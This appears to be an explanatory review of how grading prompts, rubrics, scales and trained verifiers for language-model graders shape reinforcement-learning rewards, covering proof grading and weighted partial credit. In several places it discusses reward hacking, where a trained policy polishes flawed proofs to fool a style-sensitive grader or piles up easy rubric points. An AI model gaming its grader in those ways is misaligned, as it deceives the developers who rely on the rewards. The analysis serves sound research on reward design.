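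This doesn't prove that the graders overreacted, because the human annotators worked from different instructions, and the graders' rules may have differed more from one another than the annotators' did. But a developer who relaxes a rubric to help borderline answers should expect many apparently clear verdicts to change too.

A stricter instruction can also conflict with the rest of the rubric. Habibullah and colleagues used exam rubrics that awarded partial marks, but their harsh prompt forbade partial credit for code that did not run. They read the explanations from two of the grading runs by hand. In 20% of the zero-scored submissions in one run and 43% in the other, the grader had itemized partial credit in its explanation. Training code that reads only the score would give the policy no reward for that work.

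### The Judge Card

Weng and colleagues propose that benchmark developers publish a Judge Card, a standard report on the grader they used. It identifies the model version, the audit date, the rules, the data and the output settings. It then lists the random variation, the excess flips for each kind of rewrite, the size and direction of the strict-to-lenient shift, and the number of replies that the software could not parse. A summary score combines three of the results:

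score = 1 − 5 × [ 0.4 × E + 0.3 × (1 − R) + 0.3 × U ]

Here E is the average excess for equivalent rewrites, with negative values set to zero, and R is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go from unsafe to safe. U is the share of "unreasonable" flips, which are flips that follow an equivalent rewrite on a record whose two human labels agree. The score can't fall below zero.

GPT-5.6 Sol had no excess flips and a perfect R, but 31% of its flips were unreasonable. That alone lowered its score to 0.54, which the card classes as "fragile". GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.70, although it was slightly more sensitive to rewording.

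Random variation could explain all of GPT-5.6 Sol's 31%, because U does not subtract it. Three of the study's five kinds of rewrite preserved meaning (the other two weakened the obligations or reversed the framing), and two-thirds of the records with paired human labels were clear cases. If flips were spread randomly across rewrites and records, about 40% of them would count as unreasonable.

The separate entries on the card are more useful than its summary score because they call for different remedies. Repeated grading can average out random variation, but it can't remove a grader's consistent response to one wording. To address that, a developer would have to try several wordings or combine different graders. Combining graders may help because their verdicts mostly flipped on different records.

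### Rubrics with missing criteria and criteria that graders miss

Much of a grader's strictness comes from the checks listed in its rubric. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compares three Claude models as graders of written reports, some of which missed a finding. When the prompt contained no rubric and no instruction to check for completeness, all three passed every correct report. But Sonnet also passed every report that missed a finding, while Haiku passed 83.3% of them and Opus 75.0%.

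The content of the checks affected the verdict much more than whether they appeared as a yes/no list, a paragraph or a set of scores. Adding checks did not always lower the pass rate. With a ranked list of generated checks, the pass rate fell from 20.8% for the first 4 to 2.1% for the first 8, then rose to 4.2% for all 12.

A well-written criterion is of little use if the grader doesn't follow it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench and reversed the meaning of the criteria, keeping the conversations and answers the same. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma as the grader and 32.2% with LLaMA. These low rates suggest that the graders often didn't follow the criteria, but some of the unchanged verdicts may be due to imperfect reversals, which were written by a small model, Mistral-7B. For example, if "gives the correct dose"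 became "gives a wrong dose", an answer that mentioned no dose would fail both.

The numbers assigned to a rubric's levels can also affect the verdict. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), researchers reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels but kept each level's description, then converted the scores back to the original scale. The renumbering affected every grader to some degree, whereas a grader that relied only on the descriptions would have given the same results, apart from random variation.

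Paraphrasing a whole rubric can also change how answers rank. Roy and colleagues compared scores under original and paraphrased rubrics from six rubric-writing methods. The most stable method had an average rank correlation of 0.70 between the two sets of scores, though part of the shortfall from 1 could be random variation. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which software turns the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and then adjusts the distribution of scores. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, scores changed less when the rubric was reordered or reworded than they did under methods that relied more directly on the rubric's raw text.

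### How accuracy can stay level while leniency falls

Laurène Vaugrante and Thilo Hagendorff, in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten current models as graders, with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort. The graders were given the correct answers and marked 600 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The minimal prompt contained little more than the task. The short prompt added instructions and four examples, and the detailed prompt added grading principles, a procedure and 14 examples.

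The researchers measured leniency as the share of a grader's errors that were false acceptances. The table shows this share and the approximate number of each kind of error, calculated from their totals. Each row covers 12,000 verdicts.

| Prompt | Accuracy | False acceptances | False rejections | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Short | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
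| Detailed | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

Compared with the minimal prompt, the detailed one removed about 81 false acceptances and added about 150 false rejections. This net increase of 69 errors in 12,000 verdicts lowered accuracy by only about half a point, even though false rejections tripled.

The overall figures combine two opposite effects of the detailed prompt. On 47 ambiguous answers, where fewer than 90% of the grader designs agreed, it raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.3%, mainly by preventing false acceptances. On 124 near-agreement answers, where at least 90% but not all of the designs agreed, it lowered accuracy from 98.1% to 93.6%. False rejections of near-agreement answers rose from about 14 to 139, more than half of them from DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra.

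Some of those rejections may not be mistakes. The detailed prompt explained the task more fully, but it also set a stricter standard by requiring graders to check the reasoning and fail an answer for one critical error, even if the final result looked plausible. The "correct" verdict on a near-agreement answer was whatever most of the 60 grader designs chose, and two-thirds of those designs used the shorter prompts. A grader that properly applied the stricter rule could therefore be marked wrong.

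The choice of model mattered even more than the prompt. Over the whole benchmark, leniency ranged from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. On the near-agreement answers, some of the extreme rates are based on very few errors (GPT-5.5's 0% on only five), but GPT-5.6 Terra made 57 errors, all false rejections, and Gemini made 27, all false acceptances. Gemini may have favoured the answers because a model from the same company wrote them. Lower reasoning effort did not significantly change accuracy or leniency.

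Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend using minimal prompts and cheaper settings where possible, and checking whether errors lean toward false acceptances or false rejections. The first recommendation suits researchers who need an accurate average. A developer who wants to avoid rewarding wrong answers might prefer the detailed prompt, accepting more false rejections in exchange for fewer false acceptances.

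### The same sentence on different scales

The study also tested four rating scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) on about 500 sentences for sentiment and about another 500 for toxicity. The researchers converted all the graders' scores to the 1-to-7 range and compared them with human ratings on that scale.

Changing only the rating scale shifted a grader's mean toxicity score by 0.19 points on average and by up to 0.93. For sentiment, the average shift was only 0.06. Most of the toxicity effect came from the scale of −3 to 3, which made ratings too high. The researchers suggest that graders read zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Without that scale, the average shift fell to 0.07 points and the largest to 0.29. Explaining each score in the prompt also reduced the problem.

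The choice of scale and prompt also changed which model looked best. GLM-5.3 agreed most closely with the human toxicity ratings in four of the twelve combinations of scale and prompt, but came ninth out of ten in two others. Averaging three graders that used different models, and could also use different scales and prompts, reduced the average bias by about 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment.

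### What a grader notices and what it values

Two graders can read an answer the same way and still disagree about its quality. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate perception from prioritization. Perception is how a grader compares two answers on a single quality, such as clarity or detail, and prioritization is how much that quality counts in the final choice. The team collected 50,013 pairs of answers and had 21 models choose a winner for each pair. In separate calls, the models compared the answers on 87 qualities.

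Even when two graders chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of comparisons of individual qualities. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 graders split 8 to 11 over which was better. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 who had a consistent view on insight found the first more insightful.

The 85.9% figure probably overstates how similarly graders perceive answers. It excludes two models strongly biased by answer order, and it counts only comparisons in which each grader's verdict stayed the same when the order was swapped. Agreement was much lower on some of the qualities that matter most in training. When graders chose different winners, they agreed on final-answer correctness in only 66.0% of comparisons and on factual accuracy in 64.2%, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness.

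To estimate priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a simple model to each grader's choices:

P(grader prefers A) = σ( b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇ )

Each d records which answer has more of one quality, each w is that quality's weight, and b is a constant. The weights were stable when the researchers fitted them to different halves of a grader's data, but they differed considerably between graders. Gemma-4-31B, for example, gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness. The weights summarize a grader's choices and may not match its internal computation.

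Cao and colleagues then kept the graders' judgments of individual qualities and fitted new weights to each dataset's reference labels. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 graders improved. Differences in priorities therefore account for part of the disagreement, and a developer can correct them without retraining the grader.

Rubrics had less direct control over these priorities. The researchers gave four graders a rubric naming the six most influential qualities for each dataset. This raised agreement by 1.2 to 3.0 points, while calculating the result from the same six qualities with fitted weights raised it by 2.5 to 4.8 points. For the smallest grader, Qwen3.5-4B, agreement improved even though its estimated weights moved further from the target. Naming correctness as a criterion in the prompt does not guarantee that it will decide the verdict.

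A developer can get more control by asking the grader for a separate judgment on each criterion and combining the judgments in the training code. This lets the developer set the weights, but it can't fix bad judgments, and correctness is one of the qualities on which graders disagreed most.

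## When does a grader accept flawed reasoning?

A single invalid step makes a proof wrong, even if its conclusion is true and its prose is confident and orderly. Proofs are therefore a hard test for a model grader.

A problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad asks for which exponents k a certain sum of k-th powers of binomial coefficients is divisible by n + 1 for every n. An open-weight model gave the correct answer, every even k, and offered roughly the following argument that even k work. The sum equals T, the number of certain tables of zeros and ones. If we place the n rows of a table around a circle with n + 1 positions and mark the position left over, rotation sorts these arrangements into sets of n + 1, so their total number is divisible by n + 1. Arrangements and tables match one to one, so T is also divisible by n + 1.

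The last step is false. Each table gives n + 1 arrangements, one for each possible position of the mark, so the argument proves only that (n + 1) × T is divisible by n + 1, which is true for any T. GPT-5, acting as the grader, accepted the proof and praised its "clean combinatorial construction".

The example comes from *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-5 graded 48 attempts at two hard problems from that olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7. Adding a reference solution to the prompt did not fix this, nor did taking the majority of five verdicts. If GPT-5's verdicts had been used as rewards, every rewarded proof would have been wrong, despite its 85% grading accuracy.

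Some grading prompts intentionally allow flawed reasoning. One in *$V_1$* (2026) tells the grader that it is an expert in contest mathematics and must rate only the final answer, with no credit for the quality of the method. The proof above deserves full marks under that prompt because its final answer is correct.

### Three prompts for one grader

Mahdavi and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt by giving one grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B, three different prompts. The general prompt gives instructions to check each step in order and stop at the first error, but does not specify how rigorous a proof must be. The second prompt comes from the Open Proof Corpus (OPC), a large collection of model-written proofs with human verdicts. It sets the passing score at 5 out of 7 points and lists which omissions are tolerable. The strict prompt describes a "meticulous grader" for the International Mathematical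 Olympiad (IMO), who accepts a solution only if every step is rigorously justified and reports gaps without repairing them.

The main test used 204 proofs from three 2025 competitions. A second test used solutions to 19 hard problems with whole-number answers, where a solution counted as correct if its final answer was correct. The table gives precision and recall in percent, based on the majority of five verdicts. It includes a larger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, and two versions of the Qwen grader that the researchers trained further.

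| Grader and prompt | Proofs: precision | Proofs: recall | Answers: precision | Answers: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, general | 18.28 | 99.89 | 58.21 | 74.86 |
| Qwen, OPC | 22.88 | 99.96 | 60.41 | 67.43 |
| Qwen, strict | 57.58 | 87.06 | 64.85 | 15.53 |
| Qwen, OPC, trained | 54.03 | 94.57 | 62.59 | 17.18 |
| Qwen, strict, trained | 49.66 | 95.81 | 66.29 | 22.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, general | 41.82 | 95.47 | 86.32 | 52.67 |
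| GPT-OSS-120B, strict | 94.11 | 45.09 | 94.60 | 2.00 |

If a training batch had 100 proofs and 10 were correct, the Qwen grader with the general prompt would accept about 55 of them, based on the precision and recall in the first and third rows. These would include all 10 correct proofs and 45 flawed ones. With the strict prompt, it would accept about 15, of which 9 would be correct and 6 flawed. The grader would therefore miss one correct proof with the strict prompt but reward almost 40 fewer flawed ones.

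Precision depends on what share of the proofs are correct. In the invented batch, the grader accepts half of the flawed proofs with the general prompt and 7% with the strict one. If those rates stayed the same but half of the batch were correct, precision would rise to about 67% with the general prompt and 92% with the strict one. The choice of prompt therefore matters most when correct proofs are rare, as they are on problems that the policy can barely solve. They were also rare in the real test. With another lenient prompt, the grader accepted nearly every correct proof at a precision of 16.65%, so at most about one in six of all the proofs were correct.

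Suppose the policy can't solve a problem and writes a group of eight flawed proofs, and suppose the grader's errors are independent. With the general prompt, the grader would accept some and reject others in more than 99% of such groups, so GRPO would favour some flawed proofs over others for no good reason. With the strict prompt, the grader would reject all eight in about 55% of groups, which would leave the policy unchanged. In most of the remaining groups it would accept just one, and that proof would receive an advantage of about 2.6, more than a wrongly accepted proof would usually receive under the general prompt.

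A strict prompt can also make a grader reject correct proofs, and how many it rejects depends on the model. With the strict prompt, GPT-OSS-120B reached a precision of 94% but rejected more than half of the correct proofs. On a second collection, of 429 proofs, it rejected about three-quarters of those that experts had given at least 6 points out of 7, while the Qwen grader rejected 44%. A developer who chose the strict prompt because it worked well with Qwen on the first collection might find that a larger grader almost never rewarded the policy.

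An even harsher rule had a similar result. The researchers had GPT-OSS-120B judge each step of a proof separately and accept the proof only if every step passed. Compared with judging the whole proof under the OPC prompt, this raised precision from 74% to 89% but cut recall from 79% to 36%, because one mistaken objection was enough to reject a long correct proof.

The gap between the prompts does not depend on one exact wording. Two variants of the strict prompt gave the Qwen grader a precision of 55% and 56%, while five other prompts without a rubric gave between 17% and 24%. But the strict prompt combines a role, a standard of rigour and a checking procedure, so the comparison doesn't show how much the role contributed.

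### What a grader learns from training

A developer can also train the grader. Mahdavi and colleagues trained the Qwen grader with reinforcement learning on about 3,000 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus (OPC), rewarding it whenever its verdict matched the human one. They did this once with the OPC prompt and once with the strict prompt.

Before training, the grader's F1 score on the competition proofs, which combines precision and recall, was 37 with the OPC prompt and 69 with the strict one. After training, the scores were 69 and 65. The scores probably became closer because both runs rewarded agreement with the same human verdicts, so the grader could learn how strict to be from those verdicts instead of from the prompt. Training made the grader much stricter under the OPC prompt and somewhat more lenient under the strict one.

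On these proofs, training the grader did no better than giving an untrained grader the strict prompt. On the collection with expert scores, the trained grader with the OPC prompt did a little better, with an F1 of 70 against 64 for the untrained grader with the strict prompt. The published results don't include a trained grader with the general prompt.

The results were less favorable on the test of final answers, which contains equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers to each problem. A grader that accepted solutions at random would therefore have a precision of 50%. A wrong answer guarantees that the solution contains an error. Training raised precision by only about 2 points with the OPC prompt and 1 point with the strict prompt, both within the variation between repeated runs. Recall with the OPC prompt fell from 67% to 17%, so the trained grader accepted far fewer solutions,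 and those it accepted were hardly more likely to be right.

The low recall is partly defensible, since a solution can reach the right answer without justifying it. The low precision is not defensible, because more than a third of the solutions the trained grader accepted had wrong answers.

The researchers suspect that the grader learned to recognize signs of poor style, such as missing justifications, and became better calibrated about how often to accept a proof, without getting much better at checking the mathematics. Other results in the paper support this hypothesis. On the Open Proof Corpus test set, they tried a rule that accepted only entries that contained a row of three hyphens and did not contain the word "triangle". It was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which write more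 correct proofs than others, often separate sections with hyphens.

Style could also help the grader on the competition proofs, where Gemini had written most of the correct ones, but not on the final answers, where the same two models had written both the right and the wrong solutions. That would explain why training improved grading of the proofs but not of the final answers. Alternatively, 3,000 proofs may have been too few, or too easy, to teach the grader to check harder mathematics. The researchers call for harder proofs and longer training.

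Newer graders can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) scores graders on their verdicts alone, then again requiring that their explanation and the location of the error match expert annotations. The stricter scoring lowers the share of flawed proofs counted as correctly rejected by 12.3 points on average. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected 55.8% of flawed proofs for the right reason. GPT-OSS-120B did so for only 32.0%, although it accepted more than 95% of valid proofs.

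A reward based only on the verdict is the same whether the grader rejects a flawed proof because it found the error or because it disliked the style. If the policy then polishes the proof without fixing the error, a grader that relied on style may accept it.

### Marking schemes and partial credit

Olympiad judges award a proof up to 7 points, usually with a marking scheme that assigns points to particular steps. Without such a scheme, model graders tend to be too generous to weak work. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with only a generic scale that ran from "no progress" to "perfect". The model separated complete proofs from incomplete ones well, but it almost never gave less than 3 points, even to proofs that human judges had scored 0.

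To address this problem, *RefGrader* finds a reference solution similar to the submitted proof, breaks that solution into steps and distributes the 7 points among them. On proofs from MathArena, a project that publishes human grades for models' competition solutions, the generic scale produced an average error of 2.32 points. Adding only a reference solution, which doesn't show how much credit a partial proof deserves, reduced the error to 2.27. Adding a scheme for dividing the points as well reduced it to between 1.26 and 1.50, depending on how the scheme assigned them.

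*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of that question by simplifying the scale. It uses four grades: 7 for a correct proof, 6 for an almost correct one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly incorrect one with some relevant results, and 0 for the rest. Its ProofAutoGrader, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, also receives a reference solution and guidelines specific to the problem.

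With only four grades, the grader doesn't have to make fine distinctions in the middle of the scale, which graders find hardest. But a half-finished proof fits none of the grades well, and the choice between "partial" and "almost" changes its score by 5 points. A policy trained on these grades would gain little from turning a weak start into half a proof, and if the grader mistook a fatal gap for a minor one, the policy would get nearly full marks. Luong and colleagues designed the grades for evaluation. They let human experts give any whole number from 0 to 7, and they base their main results on the experts' scores.

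*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed comparison. Experts scored 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems from 0 to 7, and several models then graded the same proofs. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3, the strongest grader, scored proofs 0.92 points too high on average. It gave poor proofs (0 to 2 points) about 1.7 points too many, but gave good proofs (5 to 7 points) about 0.8 points fewer than it did with the extra material. Such a grader narrows the gap between the scores of good and bad proofs, and subtracting the group average doesn't correct that.

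The researchers also varied the instructions while keeping the reference solution and marking scheme fixed. The flexible version allows the grader to award equivalent points for a valid alternative method, while the strict version requires it to follow the scheme closely and penalize any deviation. In the table, error and bias are in points, and a positive bias means the grader is too generous. The last column shows how closely the grader's ranking of proofs of the same problem matches the experts' ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

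| Grader | Instructions | Average error | Bias | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Flexible | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| o3 | Strict | 1.10 | −0.30 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Flexible | 1.34 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Strict | 1.23 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini | Flexible | 1.37 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini | Strict | 1.27 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

The strict instructions lowered every grader's average score by 0.3 to 0.4 points. This made scores more accurate for the two graders that were too generous, but less accurate for o3, which had almost no bias. Ma and colleagues conclude that weaker graders need stricter instructions. That is reasonable advice for getting accurate scores, but the strict instructions also made all three graders' rankings slightly worse, and rankings matter more for GRPO. The declines in ranking quality are small, and each problem had only three proofs, so they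 may not be reliable.

The grader's accuracy also depended on the marking scheme. When a new scheme replaced the original, written either by the same model or by a different one, o3 agreed less with the experts. The experts had used the original scheme, so some of the drop may have occurred because the new schemes divided the points differently but just as fairly. Either way, two developers who generate schemes for the same problems may reward different proofs.

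The final system, ProofGrader, combines five o3 runs with the flexible instructions. It gave too much credit in 10.8% of cases and too little in 12.2%. It over-credited proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used advanced techniques around a false central claim, and it sometimes treated a fatal error as a small gap in justification. It under-credited sound proofs when it deducted points for a harmless early slip, deducted twice for one flaw, or required a reason for every trivial step. A strict prompt might correct the over-crediting but make the under-crediting worse.

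### Does a finer scale help?

To test ProofGrader as a possible source of rewards, Ma and colleagues had it choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Human experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for those of a simple pass-or-fail grader and 4.62 for those of a perfect selector. The pass-or-fail grader could not rank the proofs it accepted.

Mahdavi and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the 7-point scale when choosing the best proof. They averaged 32 verdicts per proof, which helps reconcile the two results. A proof that passes on 20 of 32 yes-or-no verdicts has in effect received a graded score. Doing the same in training would require 32 calls to the grader for every proof.

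A newer study suggests that the choice of grader matters more than the choice of grading scheme. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted subtle errors into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA olympiad, with each error designed to lower the score by a set number of points. The resulting 48 proofs are nearly as polished as the originals, so they directly test whether a grader notices a flaw in a fluent argument.

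Four models graded these proofs with prompts from MathArena, ProofGrader and ProofAutoGrader, and in each case the researchers took the most common of 16 grades. All the prompts came with a reference solution and a marking scheme. A model's average bias varied by at most 0.44 points between prompts, but the difference between models was about 3 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 0.6 to 1.1 points too harsh, while Kimi-K2.5 was more than 2 points too generous with every prompt. ProofAutoGrader's prompt produced the largest bias in all four models, making harsh graders harsher and generous ones more generous. A scale that skips the middle grades could have this effect, though the prompts differ in other ways too.

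None of the four agreed with the human experts as closely as the two experts agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.76 and the best combination of model and prompt scored 0.66. Extra guidance did not help every model. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed more closely with the experts when they had no reference solution or marking scheme, because when given these they often failed to follow the solution and invented content.

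Training also helped here. Ospanov and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on artificially flawed proofs with known grades. This cut the model's bias from 3.23 points to 0.27 and raised its agreement with the reference grades from 0.02 to 0.35, still far below the experts' level. The training proofs included versions of the same six olympiad problems, so the improvement may be smaller on new problems.

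### QED-Nano

Few researchers have studied how a proof-grading prompt affects the model trained with it. The most informative case is *QED-Nano*, in which Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs. They used about 5,000 problems, each with a marking scheme written by Gemini 3 Pro. The schemes list steps that earn points, claims that earn nothing and specific deductions.

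Before training, five grading prompts were compared on 438 human-graded solutions from MathArena. The error measured how far apart the AI and human scores were after subtracting each grader's average for the problem. This removes the effect of a grader being equally generous to every solution to a problem, which GRPO ignores anyway. With GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, the errors, in points, were as follows:

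| Grading prompt | Error |
|---|---|
| Strict version of Ma and colleagues' prompt | 1.21 |
| Olympiad prompt | 1.36 |
| Flexible version of Ma and colleagues' prompt | 1.43 |
| Simple prompt | 1.56 |
| OPC prompt | 1.57 |

Qu and colleagues chose the strict prompt. It differs from the flexible one mainly in requiring the grader to follow the marking scheme and deduct points automatically for a missing step, whereas the flexible prompt describes the scheme as advisory. The strict prompt isn't entirely consistent, since it retains an instruction to give equivalent credit for a valid alternative method. Both prompts describe an "expert math proof grader" and call for "conservative partial credit" when a step is plausible but poorly justified, so neither the role nor that credit rule can explain the 0.22-point difference between the prompts.

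The adapted OPC prompt warns that language models often bluff and asks the grader to be "very careful and strict", but it did no better than the simple prompt, which has no such warning. Specific rules seem to have mattered more than a stern tone, as in the exam study by Habibullah and colleagues, although these prompts differ in several ways at once.

The result also seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues' finding that strict instructions made rankings slightly worse. However, the measures differ, since one depends on the size of the gaps between proofs and the other only on their order. The graders differ too, and GPT-OSS-20B may be weak enough to need firmer rules. Qu and colleagues' comparison within problems is more informative because they had about 20 solutions per problem instead of three, but they had only 22 problems and report no margin of error.

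The policy first learned to imitate a much larger model's proofs and was then trained with GRPO on the grader's scores. The next table gives its results in percent. The first two benchmarks test proofs, which Gemini 3 Pro grades, and the third tests short final answers.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
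| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

Imitation accounts for almost the whole gain on IMO-ProofBench. Reinforcement learning added 11.6 points on ProofBench and 10 on IMO-AnswerBench. The training grader was modeled on the prompt and marking schemes of Ma and colleagues, who also created ProofBench, so part of the ProofBench gain could reflect a closer fit to one style of grading. The IMO-AnswerBench gain is harder to explain this way, because a longer or neater argument doesn't make a wrong final answer right. But the reinforcement learning stage also taught the policy to summarize its work and continue from the summary, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the grader.

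An experienced human evaluator read a sample of the policy's proofs and found no clear sign of reward hacking. The evaluator mostly agreed with Gemini 3 Pro, the grader used for testing, whose grades were occasionally a little higher. They disagreed sharply on only one problem, where the policy had submitted a long geometric calculation with an algebraic error. This comparison doesn't show whether the policy had learned to exploit GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller grader used in training.

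Qu and colleagues compared five grader prompts, but they report no policies trained with the four that performed worse. The strict prompt's lower error is a good reason to expect a better training signal. It remains unknown whether training with the flexible prompt would have produced a worse policy, or how much worse.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

QED-Nano imitated a larger model, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which has 685 billion parameters. Its developers trained a dedicated grader instead of relying on a prompt alone. The grader scores a proof 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0.5 for proofs that are sound overall but have minor errors or omissions. This scale leaves less room for disputes about partial credit than a 7-point scale, but still separates nearly complete proofs from complete and failed ones.

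A grader that learns only to match human scores can give a flawed proof the right score but cite an invented error. DeepSeekMath-V2 therefore adds what its developers call meta-verification, a second check on whether the problems the grader names exist. They report that this largely reduced invented criticisms. Meta-verification addresses the weakness that *AdvancedMathBench* measures. It matters more in this system than in one that uses only the score, because the policy also learns to find and fix problems in its own proofs before submitting them, and an invented criticism could lead it to rewrite a correct step.

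A strict standard of proof can do harm when the task doesn't require it. Qu and colleagues applied DeepSeekMath-V2's procedure, which repeatedly checks and revises proofs, to problems that need only a final answer. It lowered QED-Nano's accuracy from 66.3% to 58.3% because it rejected correct solutions that skipped details and sometimes replaced them with wrong ones that looked more rigorous. The same procedure raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.8%, so the effect depends on the model. The experiment involved no training, but a policy rewarded by the same standard would face similar pressure.

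With extra computing time for each problem, DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 IMO and the 2024 Chinese olympiad, and a near-perfect score on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. These results show that a policy trained on a model's grades can learn to write excellent proofs. But they don't isolate the effect of the grading prompt or the three-level scale, because the trained grader, the check on its criticisms, the policy's self-checking and the extra computing time all contributed.

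## What does partial credit across criteria teach a model?

An olympiad marking scheme divides a proof's points among steps towards one result. Rubrics for medical, legal or scientific questions more often list separate requirements, and a developer has to choose how to combine them into one reward. Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. In explicit aggregation, the grader judges each criterion separately, and the training code calculates a normalized weighted sum:

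r = ( w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ ) / ( w₁ + … + wₖ )

Each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise, and each w is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole rubric, with labels such as "essential" and "optional", and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, so the grader decides how much each criterion counts.

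In one set of experiments, implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Explicit aggregation shows which criteria earned the reward, and it is still more common.

### Why partial credit helps

Early in training, a policy rarely writes an answer that meets every criterion. Suppose a rubric has five equal criteria, and four sampled answers meet 0, 1, 3 and 4 of them. If only a complete answer earned a reward, all four would get zero and the policy would learn nothing from them under GRPO. The weighted sum gives them rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, so their advantages are −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. The policy can therefore improve before it produces a complete answer.

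Bhattarai and colleagues add that a sum averages out some of the grader's mistakes. If the errors on separate criteria are independent and each has variance τ², the variance of the error in the reward is

τ² / M, where M = ( sum of the weights )² / ( sum of the squared weights )

With ten equal criteria, M is 10. Unequal weights reduce the benefit. With one criterion of weight 5 and five of weight 1, M is only 3.3. The formula doesn't cover errors that the criteria share. If confident prose makes a grader more generous on every criterion, adding criteria won't reduce that error. The formula also doesn't show that a sum is less noisy than a single overall rating, because that depends on how noisy the rating is.

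Their training run is consistent with the case for partial credit but doesn't test it directly. They turned about 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions with 5 to 10 weighted criteria each. On unseen questions, GRPO reached a rubric score of 71.7%, compared with 41.8% for supervised training on questions and answers from the same documents.

The gains on outside benchmarks were uneven. Accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K (school mathematics) and from 50.1% to 52.9% on MATH (competition problems). On GPQA (graduate-level science), it rose from 25.2% to 33.9% on the main set and from 24.2% to 32.3% on the Diamond set. The researchers suggest that GPQA benefits most because it resembles the training questions. But GPQA has four options per question, so the original model did no better than guessing, and some of the gain could come from handling the multiple-choice format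 better. The researchers also did not train a policy with an all-or-nothing version of the same rubrics, so the results don't isolate the effect of partial credit.

### How easy criteria make up for a hard one

The main objection to a weighted sum is that meeting some criteria can make up for failing others. Suppose a rubric has one critical criterion of weight 5, such as sending a patient to hospital, and five easy ones of weight 1, such as a reminder to drink water. An answer that fails the critical criterion but meets the other five earns 5 points out of 10, or half the reward, the same as an answer that meets only the critical one.

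Real rubrics can give more credit to wrong answers. One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Only one of the rubric's seven criteria requires the recommended dose. With the weights they used in training (1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall), an answer with the wrong dose could still earn 81% of the reward.

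A high weight doesn't guarantee that the policy will work on the critical criterion. In the invented example, the expected reward is

0.5 × p(critical) + 0.1 × [ p(easy 1) + … + p(easy 5) ]

where each p is the probability that the policy meets the criterion. The policy gains more from the easy criteria whenever their probabilities together rise by more than five times as much as the critical one. Suppose an update could raise the critical probability by 2 percentage points, because the decision requires medical reasoning that the policy lacks, or raise each easy probability by 20 points, because the policy only has to add some stock advice. The first change is worth 0.01 and the second 0.10.

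GRPO strengthens this tendency. If the policy meets the critical criterion in 2% of its answers, about 85% of groups of eight contain no answer that meets it, so every difference in reward within those groups comes from the easy criteria.

The policy eventually earns all the easy points, and after that only the critical criterion can raise the reward. This might happen quickly with six criteria, but with 30 the policy can keep gaining minor points for much longer, and its answers may become long and unfocused.

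### Higher coverage and worse medical answers

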